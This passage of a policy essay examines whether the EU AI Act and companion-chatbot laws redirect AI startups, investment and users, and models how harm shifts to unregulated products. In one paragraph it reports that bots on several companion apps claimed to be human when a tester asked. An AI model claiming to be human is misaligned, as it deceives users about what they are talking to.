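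This would be a clear case of redirection, since the same engineers would move from a regulated use to an unregulated one. But the company was only considering the move, and the costs it could name came from the existing medical device law. It also already had a creative business, which made switching unusually easy. Another of its medical projects had failed for a different reason. The team had trained a model to predict how much donated blood hospitals would need, so that less of it expired. The team had to stop because the hospitals' data protection officers had no way to give it the training data.

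### Funding by risk tier in Germany

Four years later, the appliedAI Institute for Europe checked whether investors had given less to high-risk startups. It had classified 559 German AI startups under the Act, about a quarter of them as high-risk, and added up what each had raised by July 2024. High-risk startups had raised €7.2 million on average, compared with €5.7 million for those in the lowest tier and €8.7 million for those with transparency duties. A few large deals pulled up all three averages. The medians were between €1.4 million and €2.4 million.

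The institute concludes that funding did not yet reflect compliance costs, and calls this a descriptive finding. The data could hardly have shown an effect, because they date from July 2024, the month before the Act came into force. The figures are also totals since each company's founding, up to ten years earlier, so they mix money raised before the 2021 proposal with money raised after it.

Two further problems could each hide a real effect. First, the institute left out startups that had closed, been sold or moved their headquarters out of Germany, though companies might close or move in response to a strict rule. Second, average funding covers only startups that exist. If the prospect of regulation had stopped 50 weak medical startups from forming, the average for the remaining ones would probably have gone up. Medical products may also need more capital regardless of regulation. The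 number of startups founded in each tier each year would be much more informative than how much the surviving startups have raised.

By the estimate prepared for the Commission, first-year compliance for one product would cost 9% to 22% of all the money a typical startup in the sample had raised. For a company that had raised €50 million, the same cost would be a very small share. If the high-risk duties deter any companies, they are likely to deter small startups first, as happened with first-of-a-kind medical devices and children's videos.

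In the German sample, 13% of the 111 startups working on generative AI were high-risk, compared with 29% of the others. Strict regulation of high-risk uses may have steered founders elsewhere, but the technology itself probably accounts for much of the difference. Generative models can produce text and dialogue, so startups use them for marketing and customer service, while the software in medical scanners and vehicles mostly relies on other kinds of AI. Comparing startups by founding date within each technology would help separate the two explanations.

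### Medical AI, patents and new startups after the proposal

Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, compared health AI in Europe before and after the Act was announced. Over six years, they tracked approvals of AI medical devices, new patent filings, and venture capital for AI health-care startups in the EU. They found no sustained, statistically significant change after the announcement. The exception was the OECD funding data, in which averages differed between EU and non-EU countries, but that comparison was only descriptive.

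This counts against the idea that the announcement caused a collapse in European medical AI, but it is weaker evidence about smaller effects. A device approved in 2022 may have been in development since 2018, so approvals respond slowly to news about a future law. Medical AI is also the sector where the Act changes least, because most such devices already needed certification under European device law. A larger reaction would be more likely in hiring software, which had never needed a conformity assessment. Graham and Nur Akcan studied only health care, so their design could detect a loss of investment there but not whether the money moved to AI companions, to other AI products or out of AI.

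*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) compares the yearly average of AI patent applications to the European Patent Office in 2016–2020 with the number in 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Applications from the EU rose by 97.9%, those from the United States by 78.6% and those from the rest of the world by 102.3%. The EU's lead in growth over the United States was slightly larger among applications with inventors or applicants in several countries, which the researchers treat as higher in quality.

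The 97.9% increase does not by itself show that the trend changed, because a field growing steadily by 28% a year would show about the same increase when a single year is compared with the average of the previous five. The data also cover only one year after the proposal, and many of the inventions in the 2021 applications must date from before April.

Tomić and Dragičević also ran a stricter test. They built a "synthetic EU", a weighted mix of the United States, Britain, South Korea and Switzerland that had followed the EU's path before 2021, and compared the real EU with it after that. AI's share of patents was 3.8 percentage points higher in the real EU. To see whether this could be chance, they repeated the exercise for each of 11 other countries as if it had adopted the Act. More than half showed gaps as notable as the EU's (p = 0.583), so the result is compatible with no effect.

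Patents are a poor measure of which AI products get built. The study selected them by technique, such as neural networks and machine learning, so a patent on a tumour detector and one on a conversational toy could count equally. Startups that rent a model to build a companion app may never file a patent. Tomić and Dragičević argue that regulation combined with subsidies draws innovation into the regulated field, the opposite of the claim about companions. Their results for green technology fit that argument better than one year of AI patents does. They also calculate that regulatory strictness explains only about 2% of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States. But that calculation uses a general index of product-market rules, so it doesn't measure the effect of the AI Act.

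Only one of these comparisons shows clear harm, and it looks at new companies. Two Italian students used the company database Crunchbase to track more than 55,000 AI startups from 2005 to 2023. In a difference-in-differences analysis, they found that startup formation in the EU fell significantly relative to the United States after April 2021, and the result held up in several robustness checks. They found only a slight, temporary effect from the GDPR.

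It is doubtful whether the AI Act caused the decline. ChatGPT was released midway through the period after the Act was proposed, and it set off a boom centred on American companies. A relative decline can also mean that the United States created more startups while Europe created as many as before. The gap between the two has many causes and keeps widening. Stanford HAI reports that private AI investment rose by 160% in the United States in 2025 and by 7% in Europe, and no plausible estimate of compliance costs could explain that difference.

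If the Act did cause the decline, that would be evidence against redirection within Europe. Founders who switched from a hiring tool to an entertainment app would still have founded an AI startup, so the total would have stayed the same. A falling total suggests that people left AI, moved abroad or never started a company. Some founders may also have switched to less regulated uses, but the comparison wouldn't show this because it adds all AI startups together. Crunchbase labels companies by industry, so a later study could split the same data into heavily and lightly regulated uses.

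The patent and startup results don't necessarily contradict each other. Large companies, which file many of the patents, can afford compliance staff. New companies can't, and their founders can more easily choose another sector. But both designs are weak, so the difference may be noise.

### A study that could measure the shift

None of this research compares strictly and lightly regulated uses within Europe before and after the Act. A better study would start from a list of AI startups with founding dates, funding rounds and descriptions of their first products. It would sort the products by risk tier, then follow high-risk and low-risk startups in both the EU and the United States. The American startups would show how much of any change came from technology and fashion. The possible explanations predict different patterns across these groups, relative to what would have happened without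 the Act.

| Effect of the Act | High-risk startups in the EU | Low-risk startups in the EU | High-risk startups in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirection | Fewer | More | No change |
| Shrinkage | Fewer | No change | No change |
| Relocation | Fewer | No change | More |
| Repositioning | Fewer | More, but in the same sectors | No change |

Anyone who counted only startups' risk tiers would mistake repositioning for redirection. If a company that would have ranked job applicants reformats their CVs instead, the count has one fewer high-risk startup and one more low-risk one, even though the company still makes hiring software. The researchers would need to record each startup's sector as well as its tier. They should also use descriptions from the time of founding, for example from archived websites, because companies change their wording once they know the rules.

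Sorting the products accurately would take a lot of work. The appliedAI Institute for Europe had five language models vote on each product and then had people check every result. The models' votes matched the reviewers' decisions in 90% of cases, but nearly all the mistakes overstated the risk. The models put 49 of the 270 low-risk startups in the high-risk tier, and without the human check the high-risk share would have been 35% instead of 25%. An error that large could hide the Act's effect if product descriptions became vaguer or more cautious over time.

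The study would need data from most of Europe. Suppose the Act reduced the high-risk share of new AI startups from 25% to 20%. A simple before-and-after comparison would need about 1,100 startups in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. According to Stanford HAI, investors funded 92 new AI companies in Germany and 639 across Europe in 2025. At those rates, reaching 1,100 would take 12 years in Germany alone and less than two years across Europe. An American comparison group would add random variation, so the study would then need about 1,500 European startups in each period, or a little over two years' worth.

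American startups are an imperfect comparison because the EU AI Act also applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU. Companies that sell only to American hospitals or employers would be the best choice. Researchers should exclude model developers, since their products don't fall into a single risk tier and their funding is so large that it would hide trends among other companies.

To estimate a diversion ratio, the researchers would also have to track people and money. They could identify engineers and founders who worked on medical or hiring AI before 2021, record what they built next, and compare them with people from low-risk startups. To track capital, they could use the comparison suggested earlier between more and less exposed venture funds. Engineers may not go where the capital goes. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* found that more venture capital in a country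 was associated with more AI hiring a year later, but only in one version of the analysis.

The choice of dates matters because investors may have reacted to the proposal in April 2021, to the Act's entry into force in August 2024 or to neither. The 2026 postponement allows another test because it delayed the duties for hiring and credit tools by 16 months but left the disclosure duty for chatbots on schedule. If the duties deter investment, funding for hiring and credit tools should have risen relative to funding for chatbots once investors expected the delay. But EU lawmakers reached a provisional agreement on the postponement on 7 May 2026, and the Commission published draft guidelines on what counts as high-risk on 19 May, so a recovery could come from the extra time or from greater clarity about the rules.

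Researchers could run that test in 2027. The effect of the duties themselves will take longer to measure, because the duties for hiring and credit do not apply until December 2027. If investors keep funding European startups at the 2025 rate, a large enough sample will not exist until early 2030.

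## What happened when rules reached AI companions

It will be years before there is a large enough sample of European startups, but AI companions offer an earlier test in the opposite direction. If light regulation drew developers to companions, stricter rules should drive some of them out. In 2025 and 2026, twelve American states passed laws on companion chatbots, China introduced national rules, and Italy fined the maker of Replika, one of the oldest companion apps. Bereaved families also pursued lawsuits against Character.AI, one of the largest companion companies, during this period.

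### Why companions attract developers anyway

Developers would have reasons to build companions even if every AI product faced the same rules. A small team can make one by renting a language model or adapting a publicly available one, writing a few characters and submitting the app to a store. Users often create more characters without pay. Subscriptions bring in money every month, and long conversations give developers more chances to show ads and sell in-app purchases.

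Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) puts English-language companion apps at 68 million monthly users and more than 16 million daily users, nearly a quarter of the monthly total. In 2026, Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without such a friendship used a companion, nearly four in five companion users would still have a strong in-person friendship. Autonomy found a much higher rate of use, four in five, among British people aged 18 to 24, but it counted anyone who had ever interacted with a companion.

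Estimates of companion apps' revenue vary widely. *State of AI Apps 2026* (Ma, 2026) uses data from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower to put it at $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times the figure three years earlier. Digital Today, also citing Sensor Tower, reports growth of about 30% on the previous quarter, which implies roughly $115 million in the last quarter of 2025. But Appfigures' forecast for 2025 left only about $40 million for the whole second half, after the apps earned $82 million in the first, according to bdtechtube's *AI companion apps on track to pull in $120M in 2025* (2025). The two firms must be counting different apps, so their figures can't be combined into one growth rate.

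Even on Sensor Tower's larger figures, companions' share of generative AI app revenue fell from about a fifth in the first quarter of 2023 to about 8% in the first quarter of 2026. Over that period, quarterly revenue for all generative AI apps grew from just under $60 million to $1.9 billion, with ChatGPT alone earning nearly $1.3 billion in the 2026 quarter. Differences in regulation can't explain much of the decline in companions' share, because a general assistant was about as easy to launch as a companion.

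General assistants also meet some of the demand for companionship. A survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A company can therefore earn money from lonely users without selling a companion app.

Long conversations have a drawback for developers too, because computing costs rise with every conversation, as PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out. An extra hour of play costs a video game's maker almost nothing, but a companion's developer has to run the model for every reply, so the most devoted subscribers may cost more to serve than they pay.

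### What the new rules require

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the American laws. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

| What the company must do | Where |
|---|---|
| Tell users clearly that they are talking to an AI | All twelve states |
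| Detect talk of suicide or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services | All twelve states |
| Protect minors, for example from sexual content, emotional manipulation and rewards for continued use | All except New York and Rhode Island |
| Plan further steps for users in repeated or severe crisis | Colorado, Georgia and Oregon |
| Make a commercially reasonable effort to estimate users' ages | Colorado; Georgia, where the risk of sexual content justifies it |
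| Withhold from minors any companion that could foreseeably harm them in listed ways | Connecticut |

Most state laws on AI companions cover only chatbots that seem human and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation, which seems to include general assistants. All the state laws except Hawaii's exempt bots for business use and some narrow functions, such as a limited feature in a video game. A developer might avoid the narrower laws by deleting the bot's memory of earlier conversations, but that would remove much of what subscribers pay for, and the broader laws would still apply.

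No state requires a developer to get official approval before offering a companion. Most do require a crisis protocol first, but the developer writes it. These rules should therefore affect a developer's choice far less than medical approval does. The companion app in the earlier worked example was worth $47.0 million. Suppose its developer spends $1 million on compliance and loses 10% of its yearly margin because minors leave. The app is still worth $39.3 million. If it instead faced the medical tool's full approval burden, it would lose $9.3 million and nobody would build it.

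California's law adds a risk that is harder to estimate. Anyone who suffers an injury because a company broke the law can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The $1,000 minimum gives people with small losses a reason to sue. If a thousand users each showed an injury from the same missing notice, a small developer would owe at least $1 million.

Italy relied on data protection law, which predates today's AI companions. In February 2023, its privacy regulator ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million after finding that the company had lacked a valid legal basis for using the data and an effective way to keep children out. Replika remained available in other countries throughout, so the penalty was a cost of operating in one market and did not force Luka to abandon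 the product.

China's rules, in force since 15 July 2026, restrict the purpose of a companion more directly. According to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story, platforms may not generate content that could manipulate users' feelings and lead them into questionable decisions, or content that could trigger extreme emotions or unhealthy habits in minors. They must warn users against relying too heavily on the service, and "replacing social interaction" cannot be one of its objectives. A developer can add a warning quickly, but an app that offers a virtual boyfriend may have to become a different product to meet the last condition.

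### The lawsuits against Character.AI

Character.AI incurred heavy legal costs before most of these laws existed. In October 2024, a Florida mother sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had died by suicide after forming a romantic attachment to one of its chatbots. More families then sued. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the Florida case proceed, including claims against Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI settled several of the lawsuits in early 2026. The parties did not disclose the terms.

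The claims against Google resemble those that led DuPont to stop supplying implant makers, and they could make large AI companies reluctant to provide models for companions.

Legal pressure continued after the settlements with families. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges in a separate complaint that the characters were "designed to entice children in a manner that prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing". Disney had also demanded in 2025 that Character.AI stop using Disney characters. None of these disputes required a system for approving products before sale, and together they must have cost far more than the disclosures and crisis protocols the states now require.

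Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". That wording doesn't show how much each contributed, but the company's accounts give a rough idea. From January to August 2026, it spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which takes its figures from 404 Media's report on the chief executive's court declaration. Revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

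If Character.AI had matched that record in all eight months, it would have earned $42.4 million, or $33.4 million less than it spent on computing and staff. It would have lost about $4.2 million a month before legal costs. By August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The remaining $4 million to $5 million came from legal costs, other expenses and any revenue below the record. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, likewise reports that the company described its business as unsustainable even without the legal problems.

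The lawsuits may still have been decisive. AI companies can lose money for years if investors keep funding them, and investors have good reason to avoid a company facing claims of unknown size. Litigation may also have reduced revenue by causing the company to lose its teenage users. The accounts show that Character.AI would have needed new money even without the lawsuits, but not whether it would have found any.

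Buyers still saw value in the app. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, backed by the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, opened the bidding at $10 million. It won the auction on 2 December 2026 with a bid of more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this was cash. Disney agreed to pay a further $20 million, mainly to license some of the company's intellectual property. Together, the two bids come to about 5% of Character.AI's 2023 valuation of $1 billion.

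The sale still needs a bankruptcy judge's approval, and the hearing is due to begin on 7 December. Attorneys general from 42 states had tried to block it over children's privacy. They said the company held data on more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Under the terms announced after the auction, Smirks and Pangs will not receive any minor's account. The price suggests that an investor will buy a companion business, though at a very low valuation, without its underage users and with nine more state laws about to take effect.

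### Which pressure caused which response

The clearest response to a law came in China, where ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent shut down companion services to comply with the new rules. Companions are a minor business for these large companies, so they had little to gain by testing how strictly officials would enforce a vague ban. A startup whose only product is a companion would have more reason to stay and adapt.

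ByteDance directed users of the companion service it closed to another of its apps, which is for building AI characters and stories. The company seems to have changed its marketing more than its product, since it still offers conversations with invented people but no longer presents them as companionship. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that she doubted the rules would substantially derail companion services, because technology companies were already working on alternatives.

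Character.AI's largest product change is harder to attribute to a law. On 29 October 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reports that it first limited these users to two hours of chat a day and planned to let them make videos, stories and streams instead. California's governor had signed the state's companion law two weeks earlier, but it had not taken effect and did not ban minors from using companions. Two US senators had introduced a bill that would have banned minors from using them the day before the announcement.

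Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) links the decision to pressure from lawmakers and a "raft of lawsuits". Both probably mattered. The company went further than any American law then required, which suggests the lawsuits influenced the decision, but it may also have hoped to prevent a stricter law. JD Supra's *Social Links* calls the change a "partial ban", because teenagers could still create characters and reread old chats.

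App stores and bad publicity had already led companies to make smaller changes. Around July 2024, before the first family sued, Character.AI's rating in Apple's store rose from 12+ to 17+, which lets parents block the app with the phone's controls. In August 2025, Reuters revealed that Meta's internal guidelines had permitted its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Within weeks, Meta restricted teenagers' access to some of its AI characters. Both changes came before any state companion law had taken effect.

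Luka removed erotic role-play from its Replika app in February 2023, the same month as the Italian order, but the timing alone does not show that the order caused the removal. Luka's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, told Reuters that the order had nothing to do with the decision. She had reason to play down a regulator's influence, but also to worry about the app's reputation. A month later, after users protested, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before the change.

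The best-documented moves of staff from AI companions to general assistants happened before any of the new rules applied. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, whose chatbot Pi was meant to be kind and supportive, and put an Inflection co-founder in charge of Microsoft's consumer AI. Google rehired Character.AI's founders that August, and one of them became a leader of its Gemini project. Big companies were paying very large sums for people who could build language models, which is enough to explain both moves. Counting departures from companion companies in 2024 and 2025 as a response to regulation would therefore exaggerate the effect of regulation.

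Many other companion apps have carried on. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, asked chatbots on several of them in November 2026 whether they were human, and bots on Character.AI, Nastia and Kindroid said they were. These answers don't prove that the companies broke any of the American laws, because Phillips works at a British university and a notice elsewhere on the screen might satisfy some of those laws. From 2027, however, Washington will require companies to prevent their chatbots from expressly telling any user that they are human.

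### What users lose

Critics object that restrictions remove something many people value. Li Linlin, a 24-year-old Chinese user interviewed by the Associated Press, had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days when the service closed. Some users tried to recreate their companions by uploading old conversations to other apps. Song Wenxin, who had turned to AI when she moved to a city where she knew nobody her own age, said that not everyone has enough support in real life. Jones reports in *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* that Character.AI's limits also upset American teenagers.

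Ambrose (2026), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues against broad restrictions in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. Ambrose accepts that recent suicides and other harms establish a need for regulation, but opposes blanket bans for minors and age checks for everyone because they deny children useful tools and make adults hand over personal information. Ambrose instead proposes that parents mark a device as a child's, so that apps can detect the setting and block unsuitable content. This would protect privacy better than collecting identity documents, but it would do nothing for a child whose parents never turned the setting on.

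Child-safety advocates welcomed Character.AI's age limit, but many thought it inadequate. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports doubts about how the company would verify ages. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents families suing the company, argued that the limit did not remove the design features that encourage emotional dependence in both adults and children. It also worried about the effect of cutting off young users who had already become dependent.

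Li's grief is consistent with both positions, because people mourn losing things that are good for them and things they can't stop using. The advocates' point about adults is stronger as a criticism of the American laws. Most of those laws restrict manipulative design only for minors, while adults mainly get a disclosure and a crisis referral. A developer that earns most of its money from adults can therefore comply without changing the features that keep them talking. China's rules affect adult services much more, but they led to the abrupt closures users complained about. Whether companions do enough psychological harm to justify such losses depends on the medical and survey evidence.

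### Where the developers went

If companions and medical tools compete for the same money and engineers, stricter rules on companions should shift some of each to medical tools. None of the documented moves were into medicine. ByteDance promoted another entertainment app, Character.AI planned new creative features for teenagers, and the founders who left went to work on general assistants. The obvious alternative for someone who knows how to build a companion is another consumer product that also needs no approval.

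This weakens the original claim a little. If few people move from companions to diagnostics when companion rules tighten, few may move if medical rules are relaxed. But the comparison is imperfect, because the developers who would have preferred medicine and chose companions to avoid the FDA may be a small group that hasn't yet reacted. Company announcements also don't show what individual engineers do next. Alibaba and Tencent both work on medical AI and could have moved staff there without saying so.

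General assistants also face regulation and lawsuits. Five of the twelve state laws seem broad enough to cover them, and California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026. But their makers have many other sources of revenue, so a rule on companionship threatens a smaller part of their business. Stricter companion laws could therefore move companionship from specialised apps to large general assistants without reducing it much. The data can't yet show whether this is happening.

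It is too early to tell whether the laws have discouraged new companion apps. Revenue from companion apps rose by about 30% in the first quarter in which California's law was in force, so it did not collapse immediately. But that revenue came mostly from apps built before the law. Appfigures' count of new apps dates from mid-2025, before any state companion law had taken effect, and the AI Index doesn't track companions separately. Nine of the twelve state laws have not taken effect yet, and China's rules are less than five months old.

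China may provide the best evidence, because its developers can keep building companions and sell them abroad. *7月海外AI应用市场分析* (2026), a Chinese review of the overseas AI app market in July, describes Dootchi, a companion app that a Chinese team built mainly for foreign users. Dootchi offers relatively unrestricted conversation. It reached four million downloads in three months and did well in Latin America and the United States. The Chinese government published draft rules on companions in December 2025, so the team could have anticipated the rules. But Chinese companies were selling companions abroad well before then. Talkie, from the Shanghai company MiniMax, has more than 30 million monthly users.

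Researchers could count the companion apps Chinese teams launch at home and abroad each month, starting at least a year before the draft, and compare those counts with the same teams' launches of image and video apps. Fewer companion launches at home and more abroad would indicate that developers had moved to another market rather than to another use of AI. To see whether developers had moved to other uses, researchers would also have to follow the teams that stopped making companions altogether and record what they built next.

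## Where the risks end up

When Chinese companies closed their companion services in 2026, some users took their old conversations to other apps. A strict rule can therefore shift harm to another product even if no developer or investor moves. Total harm may fall or rise, depending on how many users switch and how dangerous the other product is.

### Leakage

Environmental economists call this problem leakage. A rule that limits pollution from some factories raises their costs, so customers buy more from exempt factories, whose emissions rise. The leakage rate is the increase outside the rule divided by the decrease inside it. In *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage*, Fowlie (2009) simulated carbon limits on California's electricity sector that exempted producers in other states. The partial rule achieved about a third of the reductions of a complete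 one, at more than twice the cost per ton. For steel in the EU, *Carbon Leakage under Incomplete Environmental Regulation* puts leakage at 25% to 30% or much higher. At 30%, a 100-ton cut by regulated plants would still lower total emissions by 70 tons.

Total emissions rise only if leakage exceeds 100%, which can happen when the plants outside the rule are much dirtier. Steel mills outside the EU usually make the same product as mills inside it, by similar methods. AI products can differ far more in how much harm each use causes, so a fairly small shift of users could cancel the benefit of a rule.

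Transport safety offers a closer parallel. In 2003, Thomas Newman and colleagues assessed a proposal to require children under two, who can travel free on a parent's lap, to use safety seats on American flights. The seats would have prevented about 0.4 deaths a year. But parents would have had to buy an extra ticket, and some would have driven instead, which is much more dangerous. The researchers calculated that deaths would rise overall if more than about 5% to 10% of families drove instead of flying. The Federal Aviation Administration decided against the requirement in 2005, partly for this reason.

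This substitution did happen with opioids. In 2010, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin reformulated the pill to make it harder to crush and inject. Users switched to heroin, a deadlier drug. William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power found that heroin deaths rose by about as much as deaths from prescription opioids fell.

### The break-even point

The same calculation applies to an AI product, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose people use a health app a million times a year, and it causes four serious harms per 100,000 uses, or 40 a year. A new rule ends its sale, and half of the uses move to a chatbot that no regulator monitors, which causes ten serious harms per 100,000 uses. Those 500,000 uses cause 50 harms a year, so the rule prevents 40 harms but leads to 50 others.

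Total harm rises whenever

user substitution > harm rate of the regulated product ÷ harm rate of the unregulated product

In this example, the threshold is 4 ÷ 10, or 40% of uses. If the chatbot were no more dangerous than the app, the threshold would be 100%, so no amount of substitution could make the rule backfire.

| What happens | Harms from the app | Harms from the chatbot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
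| No rule | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| The rule ends the app and nobody moves | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The rule ends the app and 40% of uses move | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| The rule ends the app and half of uses move | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| The rule makes the app safer; a fifth of uses leave, and half of those move | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The last row shows the outcome most rules aim for. Testing cuts the app's harm rate from four to one per 100,000 uses, but the higher price reduces its use by a fifth. Total harm falls by more than half, even though some people switch to the more dangerous chatbot. If half of the lost uses always move to the chatbot, such a rule reduces total harm as long as the app loses less than three-quarters of its use. The number of users a rule drives away therefore matters as much as how dangerous the alternative is.

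A count of harms also leaves out the good a product does. Suppose the app prevents six serious harms per 100,000 uses, for example by telling people with chest pain to call an ambulance. Removing the app avoids 40 harms but lets 60 others happen, so people are worse off even if nobody moves to the chatbot. If the app prevented only one harm per 100,000 uses and the chatbot prevented three, removing the app would be the right decision as long as fewer than about 43% of its uses moved to the chatbot.

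Some regulated products have large benefits. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, Kristina Lång and colleagues compared breast screening with and without AI. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in standard screening, where two radiologists read each scan. At those rates, a country that screened a million women without the software would find about 1,400 fewer cancers in that round. Doctors would find some of these cancers later anyway, and others might never cause illness, so fewer than 1,400 lives would be at stake. Still, a rule that kept software this good off the market for a year would have to prevent a great deal of harm to be worthwhile.

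### Where users go instead

Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, report that 34% of American adults have asked chatbots about their health for at least one of eight reasons. A quarter of all adults did so to find out what was causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. More than 5% of all ChatGPT messages are about health care, according to OpenAI figures cited in Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026).

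The health research organisation KFF (2026) found that 58% of people who had used AI for physical health in the past year later saw a doctor or another provider. Among those who had used it for mental health, 42% later saw a professional. Combined with the overall rates of use, these figures mean that about 12% of American adults, or roughly 32 million people, asked AI about their physical health without then seeing a professional. About 9%, or roughly 25 million, did the same for their mental health, and some people belong to both groups.

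Many of them would not have seen a doctor anyway, because problems such as a mild cold don't need an appointment. Cost and poor access explain some of the other cases. In KFF's poll, 19% of people who used AI for health said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. In a Gallup survey, 27% of recent users did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% were unable to pay, according to HealthDay (2026). West Health (2026), which commissioned that survey with Gallup, emphasises that more than half of users consult AI before or after seeing a doctor, as a supplement to care.

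The user substitution share in the break-even calculation concerns people who would have used a regulated AI product. These percentages don't measure it, because consumers have hardly any such products to choose from. The surveys do show that millions of people already know a free alternative, which suggests that the share could be high when a rule removes a similar app. To measure it, researchers could compare how often people in Illinois and in neighbouring states asked general chatbots about mental health before and after Illinois restricted AI therapy in August 2025. They would need data from the chatbot companies.

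Fewer people take financial advice from AI. Kemp reports in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* that three-quarters of Americans had sought guidance in the past year and that 18% of those had used AI, or about 14% of all adults. Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments* (2026) finds wider use, at 25%, but only 9% had made a saving or spending decision based on what they learned, and 5% had made a specific investment.

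The best-known figure for losses is doubtful. LLRX (2026) cites a survey in which 19% of people said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. If that means 19% of all adults, it is more than the combined share who told Verasight they had acted on AI in their saving, spending or investing. The survey came from Pearl.com, a professional services platform that competes with chatbots for people who want advice. The figure also does not subtract the gains that other users made.

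Strict rules on credit and hiring tools move decisions elsewhere. A chatbot can't lend money, so a borrower whom a bank turns away will look for another lender. An employer that gives up a hiring tool will rely more on its recruiters, and Curl and Rozenshtein point out that people have biases too. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies and found that employers were 2.1 percentage points less likely to contact applicants with distinctively Black names. A rule on hiring software reduces discrimination only if the software it removes discriminates more than the recruiters who replace it.

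It is hard to compare the fairness of a hiring tool with that of recruiters. Curl and Rozenshtein cite at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which no system can satisfy at the same time. An auditor could show that a tool treats applicants more fairly than recruiters do under one definition and less fairly under another.

### How often health advice goes wrong

Language models identify medical conditions far more reliably on their own than people do when using them. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults written medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some participants used one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in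 fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than the control group.

Much of the loss happened in the conversation, where users left out important details and could not tell the models' good suggestions from their bad ones. The three models dated from 2024. Current models are much more capable and can ask about a symptom the user forgot to mention, so the gap has probably narrowed, but testing a model alone would not show by how much.

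Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested the health section that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in January 2026, using 60 cases written by doctors. In about half of the emergencies, the system recommended less urgent care than the doctors considered necessary. It advised seeing a doctor within a day or two in some cases describing a dangerous complication of diabetes. The study didn't test what real patients would do with that advice, and someone who felt very ill might have gone to hospital anyway.

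Both studies measure errors, but the break-even calculation depends on harms. Most wrong answers hurt nobody, because the illness passes or the user asks someone else. The harm a chatbot adds also depends on what users would have done without it, as the control group in Bean's study illustrates. If they would have searched the web and done equally badly, switching to the chatbot adds no harm.

### Loneliness and dependence

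Fewer people use chatbots for emotional reasons than for information. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that one in ten American adults used them for emotional support and a smaller share for companionship. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026) reports that 39% of adults think chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, while 19% think the opposite. But when Gottfried and colleagues asked people about themselves, few said that chatbots helped or hurt their happiness or relationships.

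Trials suggest that AI companions relieve loneliness for a short time. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to one reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person and more than watching videos online. In one experiment, people who used a companion every day for a week felt less lonely after each session. These results fit what users say about the apps, but a week is too short for dependence to show.

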